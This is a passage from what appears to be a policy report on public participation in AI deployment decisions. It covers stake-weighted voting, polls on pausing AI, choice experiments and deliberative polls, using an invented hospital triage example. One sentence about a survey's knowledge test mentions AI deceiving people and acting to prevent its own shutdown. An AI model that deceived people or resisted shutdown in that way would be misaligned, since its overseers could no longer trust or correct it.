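Once there is a list of parties, the simplest rule is to count them equally. In the hospital example, with a 10% chance of a fault, halt, constrain and release then score 0, 32 and 51, so release wins. Now let the patients have a weight of w, from 0 to 1, and let the developer and the hospital share the rest equally. The weighted sums are:

- Constrain: 26w + 6(1 − w)/2 = 3 + 23w
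- Release: −10w + 61(1 − w)/2 = 30.5 − 40.5w

Constraint ranks above release when the patients' weight, w, is above 27.5/63.5, or about 0.43. An equal share is 0.33, so a fairly modest increase from there changes the decision.

"Equal" is also ambiguous, so anyone who proposes equal weights has to say whether they are for parties or for people. If the payoffs in the table are totals for each group, adding them up already counts each person once, and giving the patients extra weight for their numbers would count those numbers twice. If the payoffs describe a typical member of each group, each group should be weighted by its size. With 4,000 patients and 500 people at each of the two organisations, the patients' weight is then 0.8, and constraint wins by 21.4 to −1.9.

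Bachmann and colleagues think a democratic process should set the weights, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That would keep the developer from choosing weights that suit it, although somebody still has to decide who sits on the council. Selection by lot is one option.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a different rule, that power should be proportional to stakes. They argue that equal votes make sense in a general election because citizens have roughly similar stakes in the result. Where stakes are very unequal, an equal vote fails to show equal respect because it lets people who hardly care overrule people who care a great deal. The rule also makes Goodin's conclusion somewhat easier to accept. Everyone in the world may have some claim to be heard about a hospital in another country, but for nearly all of them the weight would be close to zero, although billions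 of very small stakes can still add up.

They support the rule with a theorem. For each pair of options, give each person a voting weight equal to the difference between the two options for that person, and let everyone vote for the option that is better for them. The option with more weight behind it is then always the one with the higher total, because the weights on the two sides are simply the gains and losses. For the hospital the votes come out as follows:

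| Choice | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or constrain | Developer 44, hospital 11 | Patients 36 | Release, 55 to 36 |
| Constrain or halt | Developer 26, patients 26 | Hospital 20 | Constrain, 52 to 20 |
| Release or halt | Developer 70 | Patients 10, hospital 9 | Release, 70 to 19 |

With one vote each, the three parties would produce a cycle: release beats constraint, constraint beats halt, and halt beats release, each by two to one. In the last row, the weights break the cycle because the developer's vote outweighs the other two combined. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when the stakes are known, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which way they would choose.

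Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing, not money, and much of the developer's 70 in the table is presumably revenue. The rule may therefore look worse in the table than it is, because the party with the most to gain gets its way. If a point for the developer counted for less than about 0.57 of a point for anyone else, constraint would have the higher total.

Angell and Huseby, who also want votes in proportion to how much a decision affects people, face the same worry about the rich. They reply that having a lot of money at stake does not necessarily give someone a strong interest. A few poor people who stand to lose a site important to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. They admit that because some rich people have many interests, they would sometimes have more influence than some poor people.

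Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would prevent this by giving everybody the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. A patient could put most of hers into the triage decision, while a developer that sells to fifty hospitals would have to spread its share thinly. Angell and Huseby object that people's say in each decision should depend on how much it affects them, whatever votes they hold elsewhere.

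Without a rule for weighing interests, people with more at stake tend to have less influence. Fung and Gray summarise Thomas Christiano's argument that they usually have less bargaining power because they would lose more by walking away. His example is a low-paid worker who needs the job to pay the rent, facing an employer who can hire someone else. A person with chest pain is similarly badly placed to choose a hospital by its triage software.

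### Comparing one person's gains with another's

All these sums treat a point for the developer as equal to a point for a patient. Suppose we double every payoff in the patients' row. The patients would still make the same choices, but the totals become 58 for constraint and 41 for release, so the collective decision changes. Both scales fit the patients' choices equally well, so we can't learn from those choices which scale is right. The economist Lionel Robbins made this kind of objection famous in the 1930s, when he argued that science has no way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

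One way to compare people's stakes is to use something outsiders can observe, such as years of life or the ability to work. Brighouse and Fleurbaey take this approach when they derive the measure of stakes from a theory of justice. This makes comparison possible, but people who disagree about what makes a life go well will disagree about the measure, and it may leave out dignity, which a patient may care about more than speed.

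A rough comparison may also be enough. If the other two parties' points stay as they are, constraint wins whenever a patient's point is worth more than about 1.53 of theirs, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.43. Someone may be confident that the right figure is above 1.53 without knowing whether it is 3 or 30.

Compensation can avoid the comparison altogether. Compared with constraint, the developer gains 44 from release and the patients lose 36. If the developer paid the patients 36, the patients would have the same expected value under release as under constraint, and the developer and the hospital would both be better off. But this works only if the developer actually pays and money can make up for the harm. A payment made in advance would do little for the family of someone who dies in the waiting room.

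Giving everyone one vote to avoid comparing their stakes still involves a comparison, because it treats all stakes as equal. This is often worse than comparing them directly.

### Priority to the worst off, before and after

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem allows for this. They replace each person's interests I with f(I), where f is a concave function, which rises more slowly as I gets higher. The weights are then differences in f, and the more sharply f bends, the more priority the worst off receive. Angell and Huseby don't want the votes to depend on social justice in this way, although they give more importance to the autonomy of people who have little of it.

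If we give priority to the worse off, we also have to decide when to judge how people fare. We can look at each party's prospects beforehand, or at how the parties end up once the system has proved sound or faulty. These two methods can give different totals under priority, though they always give the same total for plain sums, where the order of averaging and adding doesn't matter.

For a crude version, suppose that everyone starts out equally well off and that losses count double:

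| Method | Halt | Constrain | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the losses in each party's expected value | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| Double the losses in each outcome, then average | 0 | 10 | −114 |

On the first method, the patients' expected loss under release is only 10, and doubling it changes little. Constraint never beats release on this method, however much losses count, because constraint leaves the hospital with an expected loss of 20. The second method counts the 1000 the patients lose if the system is faulty. On that method, losses need to count only about 1.13 times as much as gains for constraint to beat release, and above about 2.45 times, halting is the best choice.

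The difference also matters within a group. If a faulty system will kill one patient in a thousand and nobody can tell which, everyone might have good enough prospects to accept that risk in return for faster care. If the fault instead always strikes the one patient in the thousand who has a certain rare heart condition, the number of deaths is the same, but her prospects are terrible and she has strong reason to refuse.

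People who judge a risk by prospects can point out that most of us accept ambulances driving fast, although this will sooner or later kill a pedestrian, because we might need one. Forbidding a risk that everyone would take seems to protect people against their own wishes. But the person who dies gains nothing from having had good odds. Judging by prospects also gives a developer a reason not to search the records, because discovering that the victims all have the same heart condition would change the judgement even though the system hadn't changed.

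### Imposing a risk on someone else

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, and that a benefit to a third party does not by itself override it. He rejects simply adding up risks and benefits, which would let a gain to the developer cancel a risk to a patient. Because an absolute right of this kind would forbid driving and most of medicine, Hansson allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but they all benefit from being able to travel.

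At a 10% chance of a fault, release fails this condition because it leaves patients worse off on average while the developer benefits. Constraint meets at least the part of the condition about advantage. When the chance of a fault is between about 6.6% and 9.1%, release is better for patients than having no system but worse than constraint, so whether it "works to their advantage" depends on which of the two it is compared with. The patient with the rare heart condition could object at any of these probabilities, since an average advantage across all patients is no advantage to her.

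Rights can also rule out some options before anyone weighs the interests at stake. Anna Stilz and Joseph Carens both argue for something like this in Fung and Gray's volume. Stilz points out that a minority may have a vote and still lose, so its most important interests need firmer protection than a say. Carens holds that in immigration policy, which decisions are acceptable at all matters more than who takes part in making them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey try to derive rights from their own rule, arguing that where only one person has a stake, as with her thoughts, she should have all the power. This suits freedom of thought but helps little with triage, where moving one patient up the queue moves another down.

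If the hospital's patients have a right to have a person check any ranking, release is ruled out, and constraint beats halting by 32 to 0. If they have a right against any added risk they have not agreed to, constraint is ruled out too, because a faulty system leaves them worse off by 10 even with staff checks, and only halting remains. But a right that broad would also rule out a new shift pattern for the triage nurses if it added any risk. Angell and Huseby use a more moderate form, a ban on sacrificing some people's vital interests for the benefit of others, "barring extreme cases". People can still disagree about how to word the right, much as they disagreed about weights.

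### Who takes part in practice

In most participatory AI projects, none of this is up for discussion. Delgado and colleagues sorted their 80 projects by what the participants could influence:

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Let participants help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took input on the model, its objectives or its decision thresholds | 8 |
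| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |
| Had project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved community members throughout | 3 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the review included only papers that described the design of an AI system. If participants had persuaded a team to drop the idea, there would probably have been no paper to count. The review also covers only published research up to 2023, mostly from computing conferences, so it doesn't show how often companies consult people today.

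The interviews are consistent with the numbers and don't depend on that selection in quite the same way. In the 2021 paper, Delgado and colleagues report that in parts of the public sector, legislation had already mandated AI risk assessment tools, so the people consulted could discuss how to deploy them but not whether to. The project's owners usually decided who counted as a stakeholder. One interviewee had started with the people who were easiest to contact, and regretted that this left out the groups the system was supposed to benefit. Both papers quote the same interviewee at length, so they are not independent evidence, but the 2023 paper adds that some teams were pressured from above to bring in extra stakeholders to suit the business or paying sponsors.

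Critics call this kind of exercise "pseudo-participation" because people choose among options someone else drew up, and the organisers can then describe the result as participatory. On this view, a little participation can be worse than none. It takes people's time for goals they don't share, can strengthen whoever already dominates a community, and can take the place of a more serious process.

The practitioners who defended limited participation mostly cited time constraints. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours in practice and argued that this was still better than nothing. The same person thought full participation was impossible because participants would have to come to the office, make every decision with the team, and have no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues rightly call this a straw man, since people can have a say on whether a system should exist without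 attending every meeting. But the concern about time is fair, because someone who is ill or works nights may well prefer a short survey to six workshops.

Delgado and colleagues recommend that each project state in advance how much decision-making power its participants will have, which would at least let people know what they are being invited to. A session on the wording of the triage screen can be worth two hours of a patient's time if the screen confuses people. But if the hospital has already signed the contract for full release, nothing patients say in that session can affect whether the system is halted, constrained or released, and the hospital should tell them so in the invitation.

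## Surveys and trade-off experiments

Someone too ill or too busy to attend six workshops can still answer a questionnaire. Pollsters can reach a national sample in a few days, and in 2025 and 2026 several asked Americans about slowing or stopping AI. The answers all lean towards caution, but support for an outright halt ranges from very low to almost two thirds, depending on the question.

### What Americans told pollsters

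The poll with the best sampling comes from the AP-NORC Center, which interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. They belonged to a panel that NORC recruits at random, so nobody could volunteer because they felt strongly about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Someone who answered "too fast" could want a total halt, stricter testing, or just fewer chatbots at work, so the result doesn't show support for any particular policy.

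A week earlier, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,051 adults a question closer to policy. Most wanted to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). At the end of the same month, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). These results needn't conflict, because someone can want to keep today's systems and still oppose building a far stronger one.

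The alternatives on offer matter as much as the system. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices in June 2026:

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

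A campaigner could truthfully report from this table that 63% of voters would choose a ban, or that only 21% would. In an even cleaner comparison from the same survey, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but support for the same ban fell to 38% when the alternative had mandatory safeguards.

At a 10% chance of a fault, the patients in the hospital example prefer constraint, but a pollster who offered them only halt or release would likewise record them as supporters of halting.

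The wording probably raised support for the standards too. The institute described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility with users. Across eight differently worded questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, so a majority does seem to support it, though the size of that majority is uncertain.

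The institute attached counterarguments to its main questions, which is better than asking about safety alone. But a counterargument like "regulation could slow innovation" doesn't specify how much voters would give up, as "this would delay a new cancer treatment by two years" does. Without a specific trade-off, a poll can show whether people lean towards a policy but not how much they would give up for it.

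Polls also mix the beliefs and preferences that the first section separated. In an October 2026 survey by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction, while 50% considered AI good for them personally (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Neither answer shows how much extinction risk a person would accept for the benefits, and "high risk" might mean 5% to one person and 60% to another.

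People can want rules for AI without trusting whoever would write them. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, found general support for managing AI carefully but only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. Trust in governments was often not much higher. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither US party to handle AI well.

### "Strong public buy-in"

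In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

Alongside it, the institute released a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would be far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The firm classed 64% as "not bought in", 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (2025)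 splits the 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

The most quoted result is that only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, as Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts it. Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% were those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Another 11% or so wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. Tegmark's 95% includes them, along with everyone whose answer was ambiguous or unsure.

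Some of the opinions look weakly held. In a separate set of questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although the second policy would leave no development to regulate until developers had proved safety. People may have meant that either policy would be better than the current situation, which is reasonable, but then the percentages don't measure how many people prefer one policy to the other. Among AI and machine-learning workers, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development.

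Respondents who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among high scorers on a knowledge test, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the test partly measured whether people had heard worrying news about AI, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that information in general makes people warier.

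The statement does not say how much public buy-in counts as "strong" or which public has to agree, so it is unclear what would show that the condition has been met. Hardin (2026), in the institute's announcement, writes that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in, and with 16% in favour, that is true under almost any definition. A future poll with 55% in favour would be much harder to interpret.

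The two conditions also interact, because the 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe make their support depend on the first. If scientists reached a consensus and all of these people believed it, support could rise from 16% to 50% without anyone's values changing. Winning over the whole ambiguous group would bring it to 66%. Reaching a threshold of two thirds would then depend on the few who were unsure and the 30% who said "never". A poll today can't show how many of these people would actually support it, since they were answering about a consensus that doesn't exist.

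A credible measurement would need supporters and opponents of the ban to agree on the question, the population and the level of support required before anyone saw results. The question should describe a particular system and its limits, and offer constraint as well as halt and release. Because the technology could affect everyone, the pollsters would need random samples from many countries, not only the United States. They could also use several wordings, require the agreed level of support on the least favourable one, and repeat the survey over a year or more so that the result didn't depend on one week of alarm or excitement. Surveys taken before and after discussion could show whether support lasts after people hear the other side. Even then, a majority in a poll would not amount to consent from the people who said "never", and whether they are entitled to a veto is a question about rights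 that a larger sample would not resolve.

### How a choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options whose features vary, so they have to give up some of one feature to get more of another. The researcher works out from the choices how much each feature matters to them. The hospital could run one on its triage system. The numbers here are again invented.

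The researcher first picks the attributes (the features that vary) and the levels each can take:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Your wait to see a doctor | As today; one hour shorter |
| Added chance of an extra night in hospital because the system ranked you too low | 0, 2, 5 or 10 percentage points |
| Staff check every ranking | No; yes |

These levels give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 possible systems and 120 possible pairs. That is too many questions for one patient, so the researcher selects the pairs that reveal the most about people's trade-offs and shows each patient perhaps ten. Each pair is called a choice set. If one system in a pair is better in every respect, the choice involves no trade-off, but one or two such pairs help catch people who aren't paying attention. Many designs add a third option, here "no AI system". Without it, the results show which system patients prefer but not whether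 they want one at all.

The usual analysis rests on the random-utility model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It treats the value of an option to a person as U = V + ε, where V depends on the attributes and ε covers everything the researcher can't see, such as a bad memory of one hospital night or a slip of the finger. For the triage system,

V = 0.8h − 0.16r + 0.4c

where h is 1 if the wait is an hour shorter, r is the added risk in percentage points, and c is 1 if staff check the rankings. People choose the option with the higher U. If the ε terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the probability that someone chooses A over B is

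P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

Suppose A shortens the wait by an hour and adds 2 points of risk, with no staff check, while B changes nothing. Then V(A) = 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 and V(B) = 0, so about 62% of people should choose A. If A instead adds 10 points of risk, V(A) is −0.8 and the share falls to about 31%. In a real study, the researcher observes the shares first, and a computer then searches for the coefficients (here 0.8, −0.16 and 0.4) that make the observed choices most probable.

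The maximum acceptable risk is the largest added risk a person would accept in return for a stated benefit. At that point the benefit and the risk cancel out, so for the shorter wait

0.8 − 0.16r = 0, which gives r = 0.8 / 0.16 = 5 percentage points.

In general, the most risk patients would accept is the benefit coefficient divided by the size of the risk coefficient. The staff check raises this limit to (0.8 + 0.4) / 0.16 = 7.5 points, so patients would accept more risk from a constrained system than from an unchecked one.

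Dividing the coefficients cancels the effect of how carefully patients answer. If they answered more carefully, the random part would shrink and all the coefficients would grow, perhaps to 1.6 and −0.32, but the ratio would still be 5. Dividing does not help compare different parties, because the ratio only describes how patients trade their own waiting time against their own risk.

An average can also hide disagreement among patients. If half would accept 9 points of risk and the other half only 1, the average is 5, but a system with 5 points of risk would expose the second half to five times the risk they would accept. Researchers can look for such groups by estimating separate coefficients for each.

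As with the data centres, the answer depends on the alternative. For the patients in the hospital example, the highest acceptable chance of a fault under release falls from 9.1% to 6.6% when constraint is also an option.

### Two decisions in medicine

Regulators of drugs and medical devices have faced such choices for longer than regulators of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Its makers suspended sales three months later, after patients in a trial developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills or disables. In June 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back on the market with restrictions: only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle it, patients had to enrol in a monitoring programme, and doctors were generally not to combine it with similar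 drugs.

Johnson, Van Houtven and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Sclerosis Patients' Benefit-Risk Preferences*, ran a choice experiment in which 651 patients compared treatments that differed in the number of relapses, the time until disability worsened, and the yearly risks of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML, a brain infection), liver failure and leukaemia. For a treatment that cut relapses from four to one and delayed progression from three years to five, patients would on average accept a yearly risk of up to 0.38% for death or severe disability from PML, 0.39% for death from liver failure, or 0.48% for death from leukaemia.

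When investigators re-examined more than 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials, they put the risk of PML at about one in a thousand over roughly eighteen months, well below what the average patient would accept. The experiment came out three years after the FDA decided in 2006 to bring the drug back. At the time of that decision, the agency had the re-examination of the trial patients, a monitoring plan, and an advisory committee that had heard patients plead for the drug in person. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the FDA's decision matched what patients wanted than that their measured preferences caused it.

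The risk estimate also changed. By 2012 the FDA was warning that patients with three known risk factors had about an 11 in 1,000 chance of PML in their third and fourth years of treatment, or about 0.55% a year. That is above the average limit of 0.38%. Comparing patients' preferences with a risk estimate can lead to the wrong decision if the estimate is wrong.

*Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making* (2015), by Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports a survey of 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30. The FDA wanted the data and worked with the researchers on the study. Respondents chose between imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in features including the amount and duration of weight loss, the side effects and the risk of death. The researchers used the results to build a calculator that could estimate either the highest risk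 of death patients would accept for a given weight loss or the smallest weight loss that would make a given risk worthwhile. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would need to lose about 10% of total body weight for five years to accept a 0.01% risk of death.

The FDA soon had to decide a borderline case, the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. Its makers had aimed for treated patients to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than a control group, but the difference was 8.5 points. In 2014 the agency's advisers voted 8 to 1 that the device was safe, 5 to 4 against finding it effective, and 6 to 2 that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA approved it in January 2015 for a limited group of patients and required a five-year follow-up study.

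When the FDA announced the decision, it cited the survey as showing that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it was likely to provide. It is unclear how much the survey changed the decision, because the FDA also cited the trial's longer-term data and the advisers' final vote, which supported the same decision. The survey did give the agency a reason to judge the 8.5-point result by what patients cared about, rather than by the 10-point target the trial's designers had set.

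### Choice experiments and risk acceptance in AI

The closest AI equivalent of these studies is a conjoint experiment, a method closely related to the discrete choice experiment. In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) recruited 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India in 2019. Each person saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms varied randomly in seven attributes: unemployment risk, job creation, privacy, transparency, discrimination, where they would be used, and whether they made choices between humans and things.

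Because the attributes vary independently, averaging over all the others shows how much one feature changes the probability that people ban an algorithm. In percentage points, some of the effects were:

| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment for people like you | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
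| Takes personal data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

The starred effects can't be distinguished from zero at the 5% level, and India's unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk. Economic effects mattered everywhere, while privacy and discrimination mattered most in Germany and the UK. In Germany, an algorithm that took data without consent, discriminated, chose between humans and money, and was impossible to understand had an above-average chance of a ban even when it created jobs and threatened few.

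Respondents had to ban one algorithm in each pair, so they would have banned half of those they saw even if all had been harmless. The experiment can therefore show which systems people would rather restrict, but not whether they want a ban. Ehret also had them rate each algorithm on a seven-point approval scale, which did not force a choice, and found much the same pattern. But the samples were small (under 190 people per country on average) and came from volunteers on online panels, and the Indian sample was mostly male, urban and educated. The responses were also collected three years before ChatGPT was released.

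No one can calculate a maximum acceptable risk from these results, because the calculation requires dividing by percentage points and the risks were described only in words, such as "a high risk of unemployment".

For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025 about a fictional dispute between a tenant and a landlord. In the story, both ask an AI system for legal advice, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge. The respondents wrote down the risks and benefits they saw, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The paper calls this rating "risk acceptance".

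The averages were 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, both slightly favoring the benefits. The similarity is odd because EU law treats only the mediation system as high-risk. Perhaps people saw little at stake in a rent dispute, or one five-point question was too coarse to detect the difference. People who believed that AI gives fair recommendations were more accepting of both uses, while their opinion of the German legal system made no clear difference. Together, the measured factors explained only about 11% of the variation.

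The written answers are more useful than the ratings. Respondents worried most about AI errors in both uses, but for mediation the lack of a human element came second, ahead of other technical concerns. Some would accept the system if lawyers supervised it, a preference for constraint that a scale from 1 to 5 can't record. Kieslich and colleagues did not vary the risks or the benefits, so their study shows what people consider but not how much of one benefit they would give up to reduce a given risk. A follow-up choice experiment could use the written answers to choose which attributes to vary.

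### When the numbers stop meaning much

The medical studies asked about risks of a few in a thousand or less. Debates about AI catastrophe can depend on much smaller risks, and a researcher can't estimate how people value those by extrapolating from the triage results. At −0.16 per percentage point, an added risk of one in 100,000 lowers V by 0.00016 and moves a 50% choice to 49.996%, a change no survey could detect. The coefficient also came from risks of 0 to 10 percentage points, and there is no good reason to think that people value every small increment of risk at the same rate. Many would treat one in 100,000 as zero, while others would refuse any chance of extinction whatever the benefit and so have no trade-off rate to estimate.

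People can also fail to respond to scale. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Similar insensitivity would make an estimate of acceptable risk depend on the range of risks the researcher chose. Suppose patients notice only whether a risk is the highest in the survey, and the highest one always lowers V by 1.6. If the highest risk is 2 percentage points, the coefficient is −0.8 per point and the maximum acceptable risk for the shorter wait is 1 point. If it is 20, the coefficient is −0.08 and the limit is 10 points. Researchers can check for this by giving two random halves of the sample different ranges and seeing whether the limits agree.

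Preferences about unfamiliar harms are harder to measure. Someone with multiple sclerosis knows what a relapse is like, even if the brain infection PML is new to her. Nobody has lived through a loss of control over advanced AI, so people may form a preference on the spot from the survey's description. A more vivid description would probably lead them to accept less risk, and it isn't obvious which description is neutral.

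Choice experiments help with disputes about AI because the researcher stipulates the probabilities. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely and someone who expects it can therefore answer the same question about what risk would be worth taking, and their answers might be close. Even then, they could still disagree about how large the risk is. If the public would accept one chance in 10,000 (0.01%) and informed forecasters put the risk anywhere from 0.12% to 20%, every estimate exceeds the limit, which rules out release. If the public would accept 1%, the decision depends on which forecasters are right, and decision-makers need a rule for choosing without agreed probabilities.

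The last difficulty is that respondents don't bear the consequences of their answers. A person who tells a pollster that she wants a pause doesn't give up a medicine or a job, and one who accepts a 5-point risk on a screen doesn't spend the extra night in hospital. Researchers try to reduce this problem by telling participants that their answers will inform a real decision, which works only if it is true. They eventually had a partial check on the natalizumab answers, because tens of thousands of patients chose to take the drug after the warnings. No such check is possible for superintelligence, because nobody can take it or refuse it alone. The hospital could run one during a trial by telling patients with minor injuries the estimated risk, letting them choose between the AI queue and the ordinary one, and comparing their choices with their survey answers.

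## Deliberation by citizens and stakeholders

People may form their opinions while they read a survey, so the organiser of a deliberative process gives a group information, time and the chance to argue with one another before asking what they want. Far fewer people can take part than in a poll, but they will have heard the case against their first reaction.

### From the question to the reply

The organiser starts by writing a question, and its wording can largely determine the answer. If a hospital asks forty local people "How should we use AI triage?", they can ask for staff checks but have no obvious way to reject the system. If it asks "Should we use AI triage at all, and if so, within what limits?", they can choose to halt, constrain or release it. An organiser with a financial stake in the system has a reason to prefer the narrower question, so it helps if someone independent has to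 approve the wording.

The next step is selection by lot, or sortition, which *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed for AI. Suppose the hospital writes to 10,000 random addresses and 300 people volunteer. Retired people are more often free, so 180 of the volunteers are over 65, although only a quarter of local adults are. A simple random draw of 40 volunteers would include about 24 people over 65. In a stratified draw, the organiser first sets the numbers at 10 older and 30 younger members, then draws at random within each age group. This matches the local age split, but gives older volunteers a 10 in 180 chance of selection and younger ones a 30 in 120 chance.

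Stratification corrects only for the traits the organiser selects. People who give up three weekends to discuss AI probably feel more strongly about it than those who don't, so the hospital could also ask volunteers what they think of AI and stratify by their answers.

Members then have to learn about the system. Ideally, people from opposing sides check a written briefing, and experts who disagree answer questions in person. Even so, members depend heavily on the briefing. With the patients' payoffs, a member who reads that the chance of a fault is 5% should want release, and one who reads 10% should want constraint. A briefing that gave only one of these numbers would more or less make the decision for them. Giving the range of estimates and explaining why the experts disagree would be fairer. The organiser could also split the group in half at random, give the two halves briefings by rival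 experts, and see whether their final answers differ.

Most of the discussion happens in small groups, where a moderator tries to keep anyone from dominating, but people may still go along with the group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes forums on chatbots that Meta sponsored for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to the lab's final report (2024), people who used AI and people who didn't generally moved towards each other during the discussions. They may have learned from each other, or some may just have been going along with the others. If people were mostly giving way, each small group would tend to settle on the view of its most confident members, and the groups would end up further apart than they began. An organiser who assigns people to groups at random can check for this.

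At the end, members vote or fill in a questionnaire, preferably in private. For example, nearly 600 participants in a national poll on democratic reform completed confidential questionnaires before and after the discussions, according to NORC, the research organisation that recruited them. The body that asked for advice should then say which proposals it accepts and why it rejects the others. Without a commitment to reply, people can put in a lot of work for nothing, as Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam say of online consultation in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

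### Polls, assemblies and stakeholder forums

Three formats share most of these steps but end with different products:

| Format | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred people | Survey answers from before and after the discussion |
| Citizens' assembly | A smaller group chosen by lot, often over several weekends | Recommendations that the members write and vote on |
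| Forum of organised stakeholders | Representatives of companies, unions, patient groups and so on | A negotiated text, or a record of where the parties differ |

A deliberative poll can show how many people changed their minds, but participants answer the organiser's questions and can't easily add an option. An assembly can propose new options, such as releasing the system by day, when enough nurses are on duty to notice mistakes, but it is usually too small to give precise percentages. Stakeholder representatives know their subject and can sometimes commit their organisations to a deal, which a randomly chosen nurse can't do. But they arrive with a position to defend, and people without an organisation are left unrepresented.

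In 2017, South Korea used a deliberative poll for a decision very similar to the one this report considers. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but he suspended construction and left the decision to a sample of citizens. In the first survey, about 37% favoured finishing the reactors, 28% favoured stopping and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and a final weekend of discussion, the 471 participants favoured finishing them by roughly 60% to 40%. The government resumed construction despite the president's promise and complaints from the losing side.

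The Korean citizens could choose between two answers, one of which was to halt construction of the reactors, and the builders stopped work while they deliberated. In recent public deliberations about AI, participants have not had the option of a halt, and developers have not paused their work. The comparison is limited because Korean engineers had decades of records from similar reactors.

### A national poll on Colorado's AI law

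In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in the Colorado AI Act, a state consumer-protection law. The law covers predictive systems that help make decisions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal duties of developers and deployers.

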